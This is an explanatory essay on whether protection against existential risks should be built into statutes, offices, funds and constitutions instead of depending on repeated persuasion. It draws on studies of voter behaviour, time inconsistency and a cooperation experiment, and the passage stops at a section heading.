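# Should public policy on existential risk be built into law and standing institutions rather than depend on persuasion?

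## The question and the forms that embedding can take

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Governments have the money and legal authority to reduce some of these risks, but some people who work on them doubt that existing policies are adequate. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who work on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, civil society and business. Doubt about existing policies was widespread, and several interviewees thought that governments would improve them only after a disaster. The sample was small, and the interviewees were found largely through personal contacts.

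Campaigners for better protection against existential risk mostly rely on persuading voters or politicians again each time a measure needs a decision or money. Embedding instead places responsibility for that protection in law, a standing body or a protected budget, so that it continues unless someone acts to end it. The question is whether embedding should replace persuasion, or at least take over from it once a campaign has won.

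### What makes a risk existential

The usual starting point is the definition in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which counts a risk as existential if it could cause "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently destroy most of that life's potential. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect, over how many generations) and by severity. Existential risks are at the extreme of both, because they kill people or ruin their lives and affect all or almost all future generations.

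A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, which humanity might survive. Existential risks are the most extreme of these. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills at least about 10 per cent of the world's population or does comparable damage. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the risk of human extinction.

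That last definition is narrower than Bostrom's. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists disasters that would leave people alive but be about as bad as extinction. In one, a nuclear war or pandemic reduces a small remnant of humanity to subsistence, and advanced civilization never returns. In another, technology lets a totalitarian regime take permanent control of the whole world. An official using the Code's wording would have to classify both under the wider heading, alongside disasters from which the world recovers.

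Both classes are terrible, but the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, gave a reason to separate them. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He saw it between the two wars, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years and only the total war would prevent all the history that could still follow.

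A government can act without accepting Parfit's view. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that greater efforts against catastrophe can be justified by ordinary benefit-cost analysis, which compares a policy's expected benefits and costs in money terms. They also think a democracy should not use arguments from the value of the far future, since these would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive.

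### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the case for embedding is that law should replace persuasion, because voters and ministers attend to extreme risks so unreliably that protection should not depend on their attention at all. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, come close to this view. They want the handling of such risks "disconnected from the day-to-day political process", partly because, as the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener has argued, nobody can learn by experience from catastrophes this rare. Yet they would still leave a good deal of politics in place. The commissioner for extreme risks they propose for New Zealand would answer to Parliament, and they want the government to publish most of its secret register of national risks so that citizens can debate it.

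The weak claim is that a campaign still has to persuade a majority, but only once, because the policy is then embedded in law. After that, the programme continues by default when people stop paying attention, whereas before it would have ended.

Invented numbers can illustrate the gain from embedding. Suppose a programme must win fresh support at each of ten yearly budgets, with a 90 per cent chance each time. If the votes are independent, its chance of surviving all ten is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. Now suppose that a statute keeps the programme going unless opponents repeal it, and that they have a 3 per cent chance of doing so each year. Its chance of lasting the decade is 0.97 to the power of ten, or about 74 per cent. The benefit depends on how much lower the yearly risk of repeal is than the yearly risk of losing a budget vote, which only evidence can establish.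 If the same public mood would lead legislators both to cut the funding and to repeal the statute, embedding adds very little protection.

Over centuries even a small gap would add up. The essay *Should we prioritize long-term existential risk?* notes that humanity has to avoid catastrophe in every century to come, and suggests that lasting institutions might be the best way to keep the risk low throughout. The essay gives this argument a confidence level of "unlikely", a fair warning that reasoning about such long periods is speculative.

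A more immediate problem with the strong claim is that somebody has to pass the law. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) called for a binding international halt to AI escalation. The reply *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* asked how such a law could come about without a political movement behind it.

### Why governments neglect the distant future

People who do not yet exist cannot vote, lobby, sue or give money to a party. Bliss (2024) interviewed 53 people for *Existential Advocacy*, the first empirical study of lawyers who work on existential risk. One interviewee said future people "don't get to chime in because: no time travel". Another said that when advocates raise the subject, lawmakers tend to answer that there are too many "crocodiles closer to the boat".

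Geography makes the problem worse because, as Jones and colleagues point out, a country that acts to reduce a global risk bears the cost itself, while people all over the world benefit, including many who have not been born. A finance minister who looks only at the national accounts will therefore tend to spend too little on reducing such risks.

Still, the absence of future people cannot be the whole explanation, because an extinction-level pandemic would kill today's voters as well, and governments prepare poorly for that too. The broader failing is political short-termism, the tendency of governments to give later effects less weight than their size and likelihood warrant. John and MacAskill sort its causes into three classes in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*.

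Epistemic causes lie in what decision-makers know, and they mislead even people with good intentions. John and MacAskill's example is the coronavirus of 2020. Officials may have assumed that it would behave like SARS and MERS, the related diseases they remembered, when they could have made a forecast from the new virus's own rate of spread and fatality. (Some discounting of the future is perfectly rational, John and MacAskill add, because distant effects really are harder to predict.)

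Motivational causes lie in what decision-makers want. A politician who acts for family, friends and community will favour people now alive, because nobody has personal ties to people who will live centuries from now, and better information does not change this.

Institutions can keep even a well-informed, well-meaning politician from acting for the long term. Elections are the standard example, because officials who must face the voters within two to five years have reason to choose benefits that show quickly and to push costs into the future. John and MacAskill also stress the lack of strong commitment devices, which are arrangements that make a plan hard to abandon later. If people expect the next government to divert money set aside for the long term, they have little reason to support setting it aside.

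Embedding acts mostly on the institutional causes, because a statute can force somebody to gather information but cannot make a minister care about the year 2300. A statute can also preserve a mistake. Boyd and Wilson note that New Zealand's pandemic plans concentrated on influenza and overlooked coronaviruses. Permanent legal protection for those plans would have preserved that omission too.

### Five forms of embedding

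*Institutions for Future Generations* (John 2019) lists 33 designs, from royal commissions to a fourth branch of government. Five basic forms, ranging roughly from weak to strong, matter most to the question of what lasts.

The weakest form is executive policy, which is a plan, team or instruction that a government adopts on its own authority. A statutory duty is an obligation that legislation places on a public body. For example, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on global catastrophic risk every ten years, and Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the department has published its first assessment. An independent office has its own mandate and some distance from ministers. It is called a guardian office if its mandate is to speak or act for future generations. A 2015 Welsh act combines a statutory duty with a guardian office. Ring-fenced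 funding is money that a law reserves for one purpose, so that it is not fully renegotiated in each new budget.

A constitutional clause is at the strong end of the range. It is the usual way to entrench a rule, which means protecting it from repeal by an ordinary majority. John takes three conditions for entrenchment from the political theorist González-Ricoy. The document containing the rule must rank above ordinary statutes, amending it must be harder than passing a normal law, and an independent body must be able to review statutes that may conflict with it. The review condition usually requires the clause to be justiciable, meaning that a court can rule on it and enforce it.

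| Form | Who can undo it openly, and how | How it can fail without repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Executive policy | The present or next government, by a decision that needs no vote | The work stops when its champion leaves. Boyd and Wilson report that a New Zealand series on risk ceased when the chief science adviser's term ended and the government changed |
| Statutory duty | The legislature, by an ordinary repealing act | The responsible body complies late or thinly, and nobody enforces the duty |
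| Independent office | The legislature, by abolishing the office or merging it with others | Those in charge leave the post vacant or cut its budget. Israel never appointed a second commissioner for future generations, as Jones and colleagues recount |
| Ring-fenced fund | The legislature, by changing the law that reserves the money | Ministers stretch the purpose of the fund, or cut other spending on the same problem by an equal amount |
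| Constitutional clause | Whoever can meet the amendment rule, often a supermajority or a referendum; or a party strong enough to replace the constitution | Courts read the clause narrowly, or the legislature never passes the laws that would give it effect |

A duty, an office and a fund usually have the same legal protection, because one ordinary majority can repeal any of them. But an office adds a salaried person with a public platform who will object to repeal, and a fund adds recipients who would lose money. Legal protection clearly increases from executive policy to statute and from statute to constitution, though by how much varies by country. A British government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can repeal most acts if it is willing to spend the parliamentary time. In the United States, repeal needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes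 to override a veto.

The right-hand column may matter more than the middle one. Repeal is public and gives defenders a specific proposal to oppose, which neglect seldom does. Boyd and Wilson describe a legally required Public Health Advisory Committee in New Zealand that an unsympathetic government left powerless. They conclude that a body for extreme risks would need guaranteed funding and fixed reporting requirements in its founding statute, which would combine several rows of the table.

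Combining several forms of embedding also has limits. From 2008, Hungary had a commissioner for future generations with legal powers, a parliamentary mandate and a constitutional right to a healthy environment to defend. After the Fidesz party came to power, it drafted a new constitution that merged the country's four commissioners into one and greatly reduced the environmental mandate.

### Where the idea comes from

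This proposal brings together two bodies of writing. One concerns catastrophe, and its modern legal strand begins with the American judge Richard Posner. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner asked how law and social science could help with disasters that people find hard to grasp. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, summarizes the book as covering four risks, including asteroid impacts, whose worst cases could end advanced civilization. Posner also suggested creating a "Center for Catastrophic-Risk Assessment and Response", which the Complete Review highlights in its review of the book.

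Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, cites an official estimate that the flooding of New Orleans had a probability of 0.33 per cent in any year. That comes to almost 10 per cent over thirty years, but in any single budget the danger looks remote enough to put off. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, found that American benefit-cost analysis routinely covers car safety and air quality but has largely left out catastrophic risk, mainly for procedural reasons.

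The other body of writing is about how institutions might represent future generations. Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and Israel's created its commission in 2001, both before Posner's book. Researchers then collected the cases and drew up proposals. John and MacAskill's chapter appeared in *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), next to one by Lord Bird, the founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, who argued for future generations legislation in Britain. Research and lobbying were closely linked, and after leading a study with colleagues, Jones helped set up a parliamentary group that supported Bird's bill.

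Because of this history, most of the tested examples concern sustainability, climate or floods. Jones and colleagues examined six institutions, in Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland, Singapore and Wales, and found that only one had explicitly considered global catastrophic or existential risks. Lessons for extinction risk are therefore inferences, some safer than others. Evidence about whether institutions survive should carry over fairly well, because a government that wants to be rid of an inconvenient office will leave the post empty or cut its budget whether the office deals with river pollution or engineered viruses.

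Evidence about how these institutions perform carries over less easily to existential risk. Floods recur, so people can see whether the defences held. The Hungarian commissioner worked largely from citizens' complaints and handled more than 200 substantive cases a year, but few citizens will file complaints about the risk of extinction. One country's statute also cannot bind a laboratory in another, and a single failure anywhere could be enough to cause extinction.

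## Why public concern is an unsteady basis for policy

Boyd and Wilson's case for taking extreme risks out of day-to-day politics rests partly on Jonathan Wiener's point that nobody can learn by experience from catastrophes this rare. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) makes this point as part of a broader account of why governments and the public neglect such risks.

The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared pasture or fishery gains by taking more, until together they ruin it. Communities can avoid this because experiencing the losses teaches them to agree on limits. Wiener's "uncommons" are rare catastrophes, which people learn from too late or never.

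### How a rare catastrophe drops out of view

People often misjudge risk because they estimate how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Plane crashes are easy to recall, so the public tends to worry about them more than experts do, and to worry less than experts about familiar causes of death such as heart disease. In *Availability Cascades*, Kuran and Sunstein studied mass scares about minor risks, including one over Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. They wanted civil servants to be better insulated from mass demands for new rules because, they argued, the public often asks for too much.

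Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, argues that public concern leads to too little action on the rarest disasters. Wiener sketches public and expert concern as two curves plotted against probability. The public's curve is higher for unusual but memorable events. The curves cross at ultra-low probabilities, where experts worry more than the public because nobody has an event to recall.

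Mass numbing and underdeterrence also add to the neglect. In mass numbing, concern fails to keep pace with the number of deaths, and may even shrink when the number is too large to picture. Underdeterrence occurs when people who could prevent a catastrophe do not expect to bear the consequences of causing it. A bank that counts on a government bailout takes bigger risks, and a disaster that destroyed the courts would also remove the threat of a lawsuit.

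Wiener concludes that the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty, justifies acting in advance. Uncertainty about an ordinary hazard shrinks as cases accumulate, so a government can sometimes wait for data, but it cannot do so with human extinction. He also cautions that more scenarios qualify for precaution as officials consider lower probabilities (his own list includes contamination brought back from outer space), and that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

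His curves are sketches with no survey figures on them, so the claim that public concern falls below expert concern needs separate evidence. Experts' warnings might also fail even if the public is attentive. In *Cassandra's Curse*, Colo (2022) modelled a game in which people contribute to a shared harm after hearing advice they cannot verify from an expert who cares only about the general welfare. When there are many contributors, the advice conveys no information and they act on what they already believed. Intuitively, this is because they know the expert wants everyone to cut back further than self-interest recommends, and so has a motive to exaggerate.

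### Sandman's five obstacles

Peter Sandman is a risk communication consultant who has spent more than forty years trying to alarm some audiences and calm others. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Sandman (2016) responded to a claim in *The Atlantic* that readers were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The comparison relied on a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, which the Stern Review of climate economics had only assumed for a model. Sandman thought even a sound number would have changed few minds, because in his experience people mostly think a risk is serious when it upsets them, and statistics seldom upset anyone.

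Mass extinction ought to be upsetting, since it is exotic, memorable and catastrophic. Sandman describes five obstacles:

1. The prospect may frighten people so much that they deny it. He thinks many people underestimated the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War because they could not bear to consider it.
2. People feel that nothing can be done, or nothing that they can do. Any driver can list ways to avoid a crash, but few people could say how to avoid an asteroid.
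3. Nobody feels personally responsible for preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war, and most people already have plenty to do.
4. Beyond a certain point people round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible". A pandemic that kills millions may worry them more than one that kills billions.
5. The precautions may upset people more than the risk. When Sandman campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons in the 1980s, part of his audience accepted the danger of war but feared Soviet domination more.

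A campaigner cannot address all five obstacles at once, because stressing how terrible a disaster would be may overcome disbelief in one listener and cause denial in another. Building policy into law would help most with the second and third obstacles, since a statute can give a named official both the job and the means to do it. It would do little about the fifth, because people who hate the precautions will fight a bill as hard as they fight a campaign.

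Sandman says the hardest task is to make people act on a risk they already know about and have stopped noticing. He cites the conventional wisdom that this takes "at least a generation", as it did for hard hats, seat belts and smoke alarms. A generation is about six American presidential terms. A frightening new risk gets attention much faster, but people usually have an "adjustment reaction", a brief overreaction before they put the risk in context and calm down. He also says that people who do become properly upset tend to stay upset for a good while. These are one practitioner's judgements, and most of the clients who hired him about unlikely catastrophes wanted the public calmer.

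### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, used American election returns to study whether voters' indifference affects what governments do, a question that consulting experience cannot answer. They combined county-level data on votes, federal spending and disaster damage for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after disasters, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and $195 million a year on preparedness, including flood control and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

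Their main equation, in simplified form, was:

*incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + b₁ × damage + b₂ × relief + b₃ × preparedness + b₄ × previous vote share*

Damage and spending cover the three years before each election, and both enter the equation as the natural logarithm of dollars per person plus one. The county effect controls for constant features of a place, such as a coastline that hurricanes often hit. The year effect controls for national conditions, such as the economy. The equation therefore tests whether the president's party won unusually many votes in a county that received unusually generous spending for that place and year.

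Relief spending won votes. The coefficient b₂ was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the county. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. The coefficient for preparedness was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Within relief spending, only payments made directly to individuals won votes, while collective relief such as clearing debris won none. This suggests that voters like receiving money. That preference cannot fully explain their indifference to preparedness, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to test whether such payments win votes.

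The paper's best-known figure is that $1 of preparedness avoids about $15 of future damage. It comes from a separate regression, in which a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles went with a 0.105 per cent fall in damage during the next cycle. The rest is arithmetic:

- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per four-year cycle, and 0.105 per cent of that is $49.4 million.
- Preparedness spending over the two earlier cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1 per cent increase cost $6.7 million.
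- Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar within a single cycle.
- A levee keeps working after that, so later cycles count too. Healy and Malhotra discounted them by 4 per cent a year for interest and 6 per cent for wear, which over four years gives factors of 1.17 and 1.26. The total is $7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1), or about $15.

This well-known figure is imprecise, since the standard error on the 0.105 implies a 95 per cent range from about $3 to about $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably return less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. Still, even $3 back for every $1 would be a good investment. The estimate covers floods, storms and similar events, and does not measure the return on preventing an engineered pandemic.

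### The incumbent's choice

Suppose a president in 2000 had $291 million to spend, or about $1 for every American. Spending it on relief would have won around 11,000 votes, at $27,000 a vote. Spending it on preparedness would have prevented more than $4 billion of damage but won no detectable votes. Most of the savings would also have come after the next election, perhaps under a president from the other party.

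11,000 votes are not many out of about 100 million. The electoral incentive to spend on relief is therefore fairly weak, except where the money can be aimed at a close state. The larger problem is that preparedness spending won no votes. Healy and Malhotra calculate that if voters had rewarded it on the same scale as relief, an extra dollar per person would have won about 0.22 percentage points, or some 220,000 votes. This figure is much larger than the one for relief because preparedness spending started at only $1.59 a person, so one more dollar was a large proportional increase.

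Voters did not clearly punish incumbents for damage either. The coefficient on damage was negative but never statistically significant. An incumbent who neglected the levees could therefore hope to lose few votes over a flood and to gain some from the relief payments that followed.

No government could send out relief cheques after human extinction, so it could not win votes through relief. The political incentive for prevention is probably weaker too. If voters did not reward protection against storms that return every few years, they seem unlikely to reward protection against an event that none of them has seen.

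### Whether voters really object to prevention

Healy and Malhotra studied votes rather than opinions, and concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Researchers who asked people for their opinions got a different answer.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. By their count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received roughly 3 per cent of the total. The public leans slightly towards relief but wants a far more even split than the government provides.

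Respondents who reported being hit by a disaster in the past ten years did not want to spend more on preparedness, and neither did those whose counties had suffered heavy damage or many injuries. Information had a clearer effect. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They moved about $5 million more of the budget to preparedness, from a starting average of $44 million, and Republicans and Democrats responded about equally.

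This is hard to reconcile with Wiener's argument, which assumes that people would learn from a catastrophe if they experienced one. Both could be true if people learn from disasters through the news. Americans saw Katrina on the news whether or not their own street flooded, so comparing flooded and dry counties would miss what people in both had learned. With an extinction risk, there is no such event for the news to show. The effect of information is encouraging but modest, and Bechtel and Mannino measured it immediately after people had read the message, so their result does not show what people would think a year later.

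The most direct challenge to Healy and Malhotra is *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which reports surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69 per cent said prevention should have priority and 20 per cent said relief should. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also favoured prevention, and the preference held in 2023, when the pandemic had receded.

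Gilens and his colleagues then described hypothetical governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

Because it is easy to reward a hypothetical governor, the researchers also looked at real votes. They found eleven state referendums on natural disaster prevention that legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all referendums referred by state legislatures over a similar period. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed a disaster, which is when supporters would choose to hold them. Still, the results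 are evidence against the view that the public dislikes paying for prevention.

Both sets of findings can be true, because the survey told respondents what each governor had spent, which real voters rarely know. Reporters cover the arrival of relief cheques but not the day a strengthened levee holds. Voters may value prevention and still fail to reward it because they don't know who provided it.

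Politicians also misread the public. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public. They found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators assumed their constituents cared more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise work on prevention, so voters never hear about it, and the next election appears to confirm the belief.

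These studies place the fault in the connection between voters and officials, not in voters' values. Gilens and his colleagues say outright that "the problem does not seem to lie with voters, but with institutions." That is a better starting point for embedding policy in law and institutions than public hostility would be. If most people already care about prevention, a campaign to make them care may be addressing the wrong problem. Winning the support needed to pass a law, which has to be done only once, may also be easier than politicians expect. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports Short's view that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, the project has support from both parties and officials explain why it is needed. However, the studies cover storms, floods and disease, and nobody in them had to choose between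 flood defences and protection from something that has never happened.

### How long attention lasts

People can support prevention in general while paying very uneven attention to any particular danger. In January 2005 experts called the flood defences of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but little changed until Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans that August. The next year 64 per cent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Support reached 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, even though most of the work would not protect it.

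Public concern about flood protection did not last, even in New Orleans. Healy and Malhotra cite polls from late 2006 in which 30 per cent of residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. Counting only the top concern in the second poll exaggerates the drop, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Some residents may also have worried less because repairs were under way.

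After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the levees were still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005. The project had continued for forty years, long after public attention faded, without providing the planned protection. Laws that keep a project going may also need to set deadlines and give someone the power to enforce them.

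A programme can also end while people still like it. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. Participants valued it. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats' vote share moved 1.9 points more in their favour in participating counties than elsewhere, which may mean that voters reward preparedness they can see, although other differences between the counties could explain the gap. The new Bush administration cancelled the scheme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. Observers credited Project Impact with limiting the damage.

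### Concern about AI

Advanced AI is a useful test of Wiener's reversal because no AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe for people to remember. The public is still worried. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In two, only 9 per cent of respondents chose the positive answer.

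The public's negative view of AI counts against the simple claim that people worry only about dangers they have already suffered. But it need not be a fear of extinction, because people encounter AI every day and have more immediate reasons to dislike it. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. Sandman observes that a seemingly new fear is usually an old one directed at something new. If people are concerned about AI mostly because they worry about work, their concern could fade when the job market improves, even if the risk of catastrophe stays the same.

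Public concern about AI has been fairly steady so far. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. It was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, jumped to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. This looks more like Sandman's lasting upset than his adjustment reaction. Answers to other questions have varied more. In polling by Bentley University and Gallup, attitudes improved for two years before the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in 2026.

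All these figures measure how concerned people are. A legislator also needs to know two other things, the first of which is how much priority people give the issue. A person can be very concerned about AI and still put rent, health care and crime first, and a question about AI alone will not show that ranking. Questions about policy come a little closer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 per cent hold that view, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* finds that 65 per cent say government has done too little to regulate AI. But respondents can want more regulation without giving up anything for it. Bechtel and Mannino's budget question, in which each dollar for preparedness meant a dollar less for relief, would be a harder test of priority.

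A second question is whether concern changes votes, which depends partly on which party the worried voters support. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. Worried voters who would never leave their party give neither side much reason to act. Those who might switch would need to know which candidates had done something about the risk, and voters lacked that information about levees.

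American opinion also has limited influence abroad. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. Governments in those 34 countries would face less public pressure to restrain their own developers, however worried Americans became.

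## What a binding rule adds to good intentions

A government can share the public's concern about a catastrophe, make a sensible plan to prevent it, and still drop the plan when the time comes to act. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The choice that looked best in advance no longer looks best when the government has to carry it out. Short-sightedness is the familiar cause, but a government that gives full weight to the future can have the same problem.

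### How a sensible plan comes apart

In an invented example, a minister counts this year's costs and benefits in full and all later ones at half their value. Buying protective equipment would cost $6 million next year and save $10 million the year after. Both amounts lie in the future, so the minister compares a cost of $3 million with a benefit of $5 million and approves the purchase. A year later, the cost is immediate and counts as $6 million, while the saving is still a year away and counts as $5 million. The minister cancels the order, despite having the same values and no new information. If this happens every year, the government always intends to buy the equipment but never does.

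A commitment device changes a later decision by adding a penalty for backing out. Suppose the minister signs a contract today with a cancellation fee of $2 million. Next year, going ahead will still look like a net loss of $1 million, but cancelling will cost $2 million, so the minister will go ahead. The minister has good reason to sign because the purchase looks worthwhile today. A statute works in a similar way, except that backing out takes parliamentary time and a public argument.

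Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that plans can fail in this way even when nobody undervalues the future. People act on what they expect the government to do later, and a government that makes the best choice at each moment may teach them to expect the wrong thing. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to live. With some invented numbers, it works like this:

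- Each of 1,000 households would gain $20,000 by building near the river instead of on higher ground. Without a levee, each could expect $80,000 of flood damage. A levee would protect them all and cost taxpayers $50 million.
- The best plan is to have no houses and no levee. If households believed that the government would never build a levee, they would stay away, since each would lose $60,000 by moving in.
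- Once the houses are there, however, a levee prevents $80 million of damage for $50 million, and a responsible government builds it.
- Households foresee this and move in. They gain $20 million between them, taxpayers pay $50 million, and the country is $30 million worse off than if the land had stayed empty.

The government made no mistake at the time of any decision. Kydland and Prescott stress that the failure is "not due to myopia". It arises because nothing makes later officials consider how expectations about their choices affect what people do now. The two men won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this article, and the prize committee noted that many policy decisions, including those on taxes and monetary policy, have the same problem.

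Simply announcing a policy of no levees would not help. *Rules vs. Discretion*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, argues that because the public has seen governments bail out flood victims before, a promise never to do it again is not credible without a binding rule. Kydland and Prescott mention a different rule, a law against building on the flood plain. That law looks easier to keep because officials would enforce it on empty land, whereas a ban on relief would require them to refuse help to families who had just lost their homes.

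Their second example, patents, is relevant to pandemics. Once a company has invented something, the public gains most if anyone can copy it, but a company that expects to lose its patent will not pay for the research. A vaccine maker deciding whether to build spare capacity similarly worries that the government will stop paying for it after ten years without a pandemic.

This second kind of time inconsistency arises only where somebody is trying to anticipate what the government will do. Kydland and Prescott contrast economic planning with "a game against nature". Expectations about policy don't affect an asteroid's path, but they do affect how laboratories, technology companies and foreign governments act. Binding rules also have a drawback, because they rule out sensible exceptions. If the river shifted and began to flood an old town, a strict ban on levees would leave residents unprotected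 even though they had never counted on being rescued.

### A game about leaving something for the next group

A binding rule can also restrain people who are making decisions at the same time. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this with an online game in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). They recruited about 3,000 Americans through Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs and paid each player 50 cents for taking part, plus up to $1 more depending on the players' choices.

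In the game, five strangers formed a "generation" and shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take between 0 and 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled to 100 for the next five people. If they took more, it did not refill and every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted five generations on average. Players gained no money by holding back, because only the strangers who came later would benefit.

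The researchers started 20 pools in which everyone chose freely how much to take. In these pools, 68 per cent of players took 10 units or fewer, which was a fair share. But if four people take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. Of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only 4 still had a full pool, 2 had one in the third generation, and none had one in the fourth.

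In another 20 games, the players voted. Each of the five proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, or middle, proposal. In all 20 games, the pool lasted until the end.

Part of the improvement came from the voting rule itself. Under free choice a single greedy player could ruin the pool, but under median voting it took three. If 68 per cent of players are cooperative and groups form at random, a group has about an 81 per cent chance of containing at least three cooperators, which would still have left nearly a fifth of the pools empty. The rest came from a change in behaviour. Under voting, 88 per cent of players proposed 10 units or fewer, which raises the chance of a cooperative majority to almost 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues attribute the change to people who are willing to hold back as long as others do. A binding vote assured them that nobody in their group would take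 more than they did.

Voting also held up fairly well when people had to restrain themselves more. With the limit lowered from 50 units to 30, a fair share was only 6 units out of a possible 20, and 71 per cent of generations still kept a full pool. Under free choice, 6 per cent did so with the easier limit of 50 units.

### Votes that bind only some people

In another version, three of the five players were bound by a vote among themselves, while the other two took whatever they liked without knowing the result. If the three voters settled on 10 units each, the other two could safely take only 20 between them.

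Partial voting looked like a reasonable compromise at first, since 14 of the 20 opening groups kept their pools. But one failure emptied a pool for good, and over all generations the share that kept a full pool fell to 32 per cent. Hauser and colleagues then simulated 10,000 pools for each rule by drawing players' real decisions at random. After 15 generations, 1.5 per cent of pools survived under partial voting and 84 per cent under full voting. The gap was so large because a pool had to survive every generation, and its chance of surviving each one was roughly 76 per cent under partial voting and 99 per cent under full voting.

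Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Hauser and Rand were more optimistic in *Cooperating with the future*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, and described good institutions as a "nudge". One reader objected that binding votes are coercive and that, without a world government, international politics will continue to resemble partial voting. This objection is strong for existential risk, because laboratories beyond the reach of a national law are in the same position as the two players not bound by the vote.

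The main result is solid. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 prominent experiments, and eight did not replicate. The voting result held up with 110 new players, and the effect was almost the same size (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.82 originally). However, they repeated only the first generation and did not retest partial voting.

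### When nobody knows where the limit is

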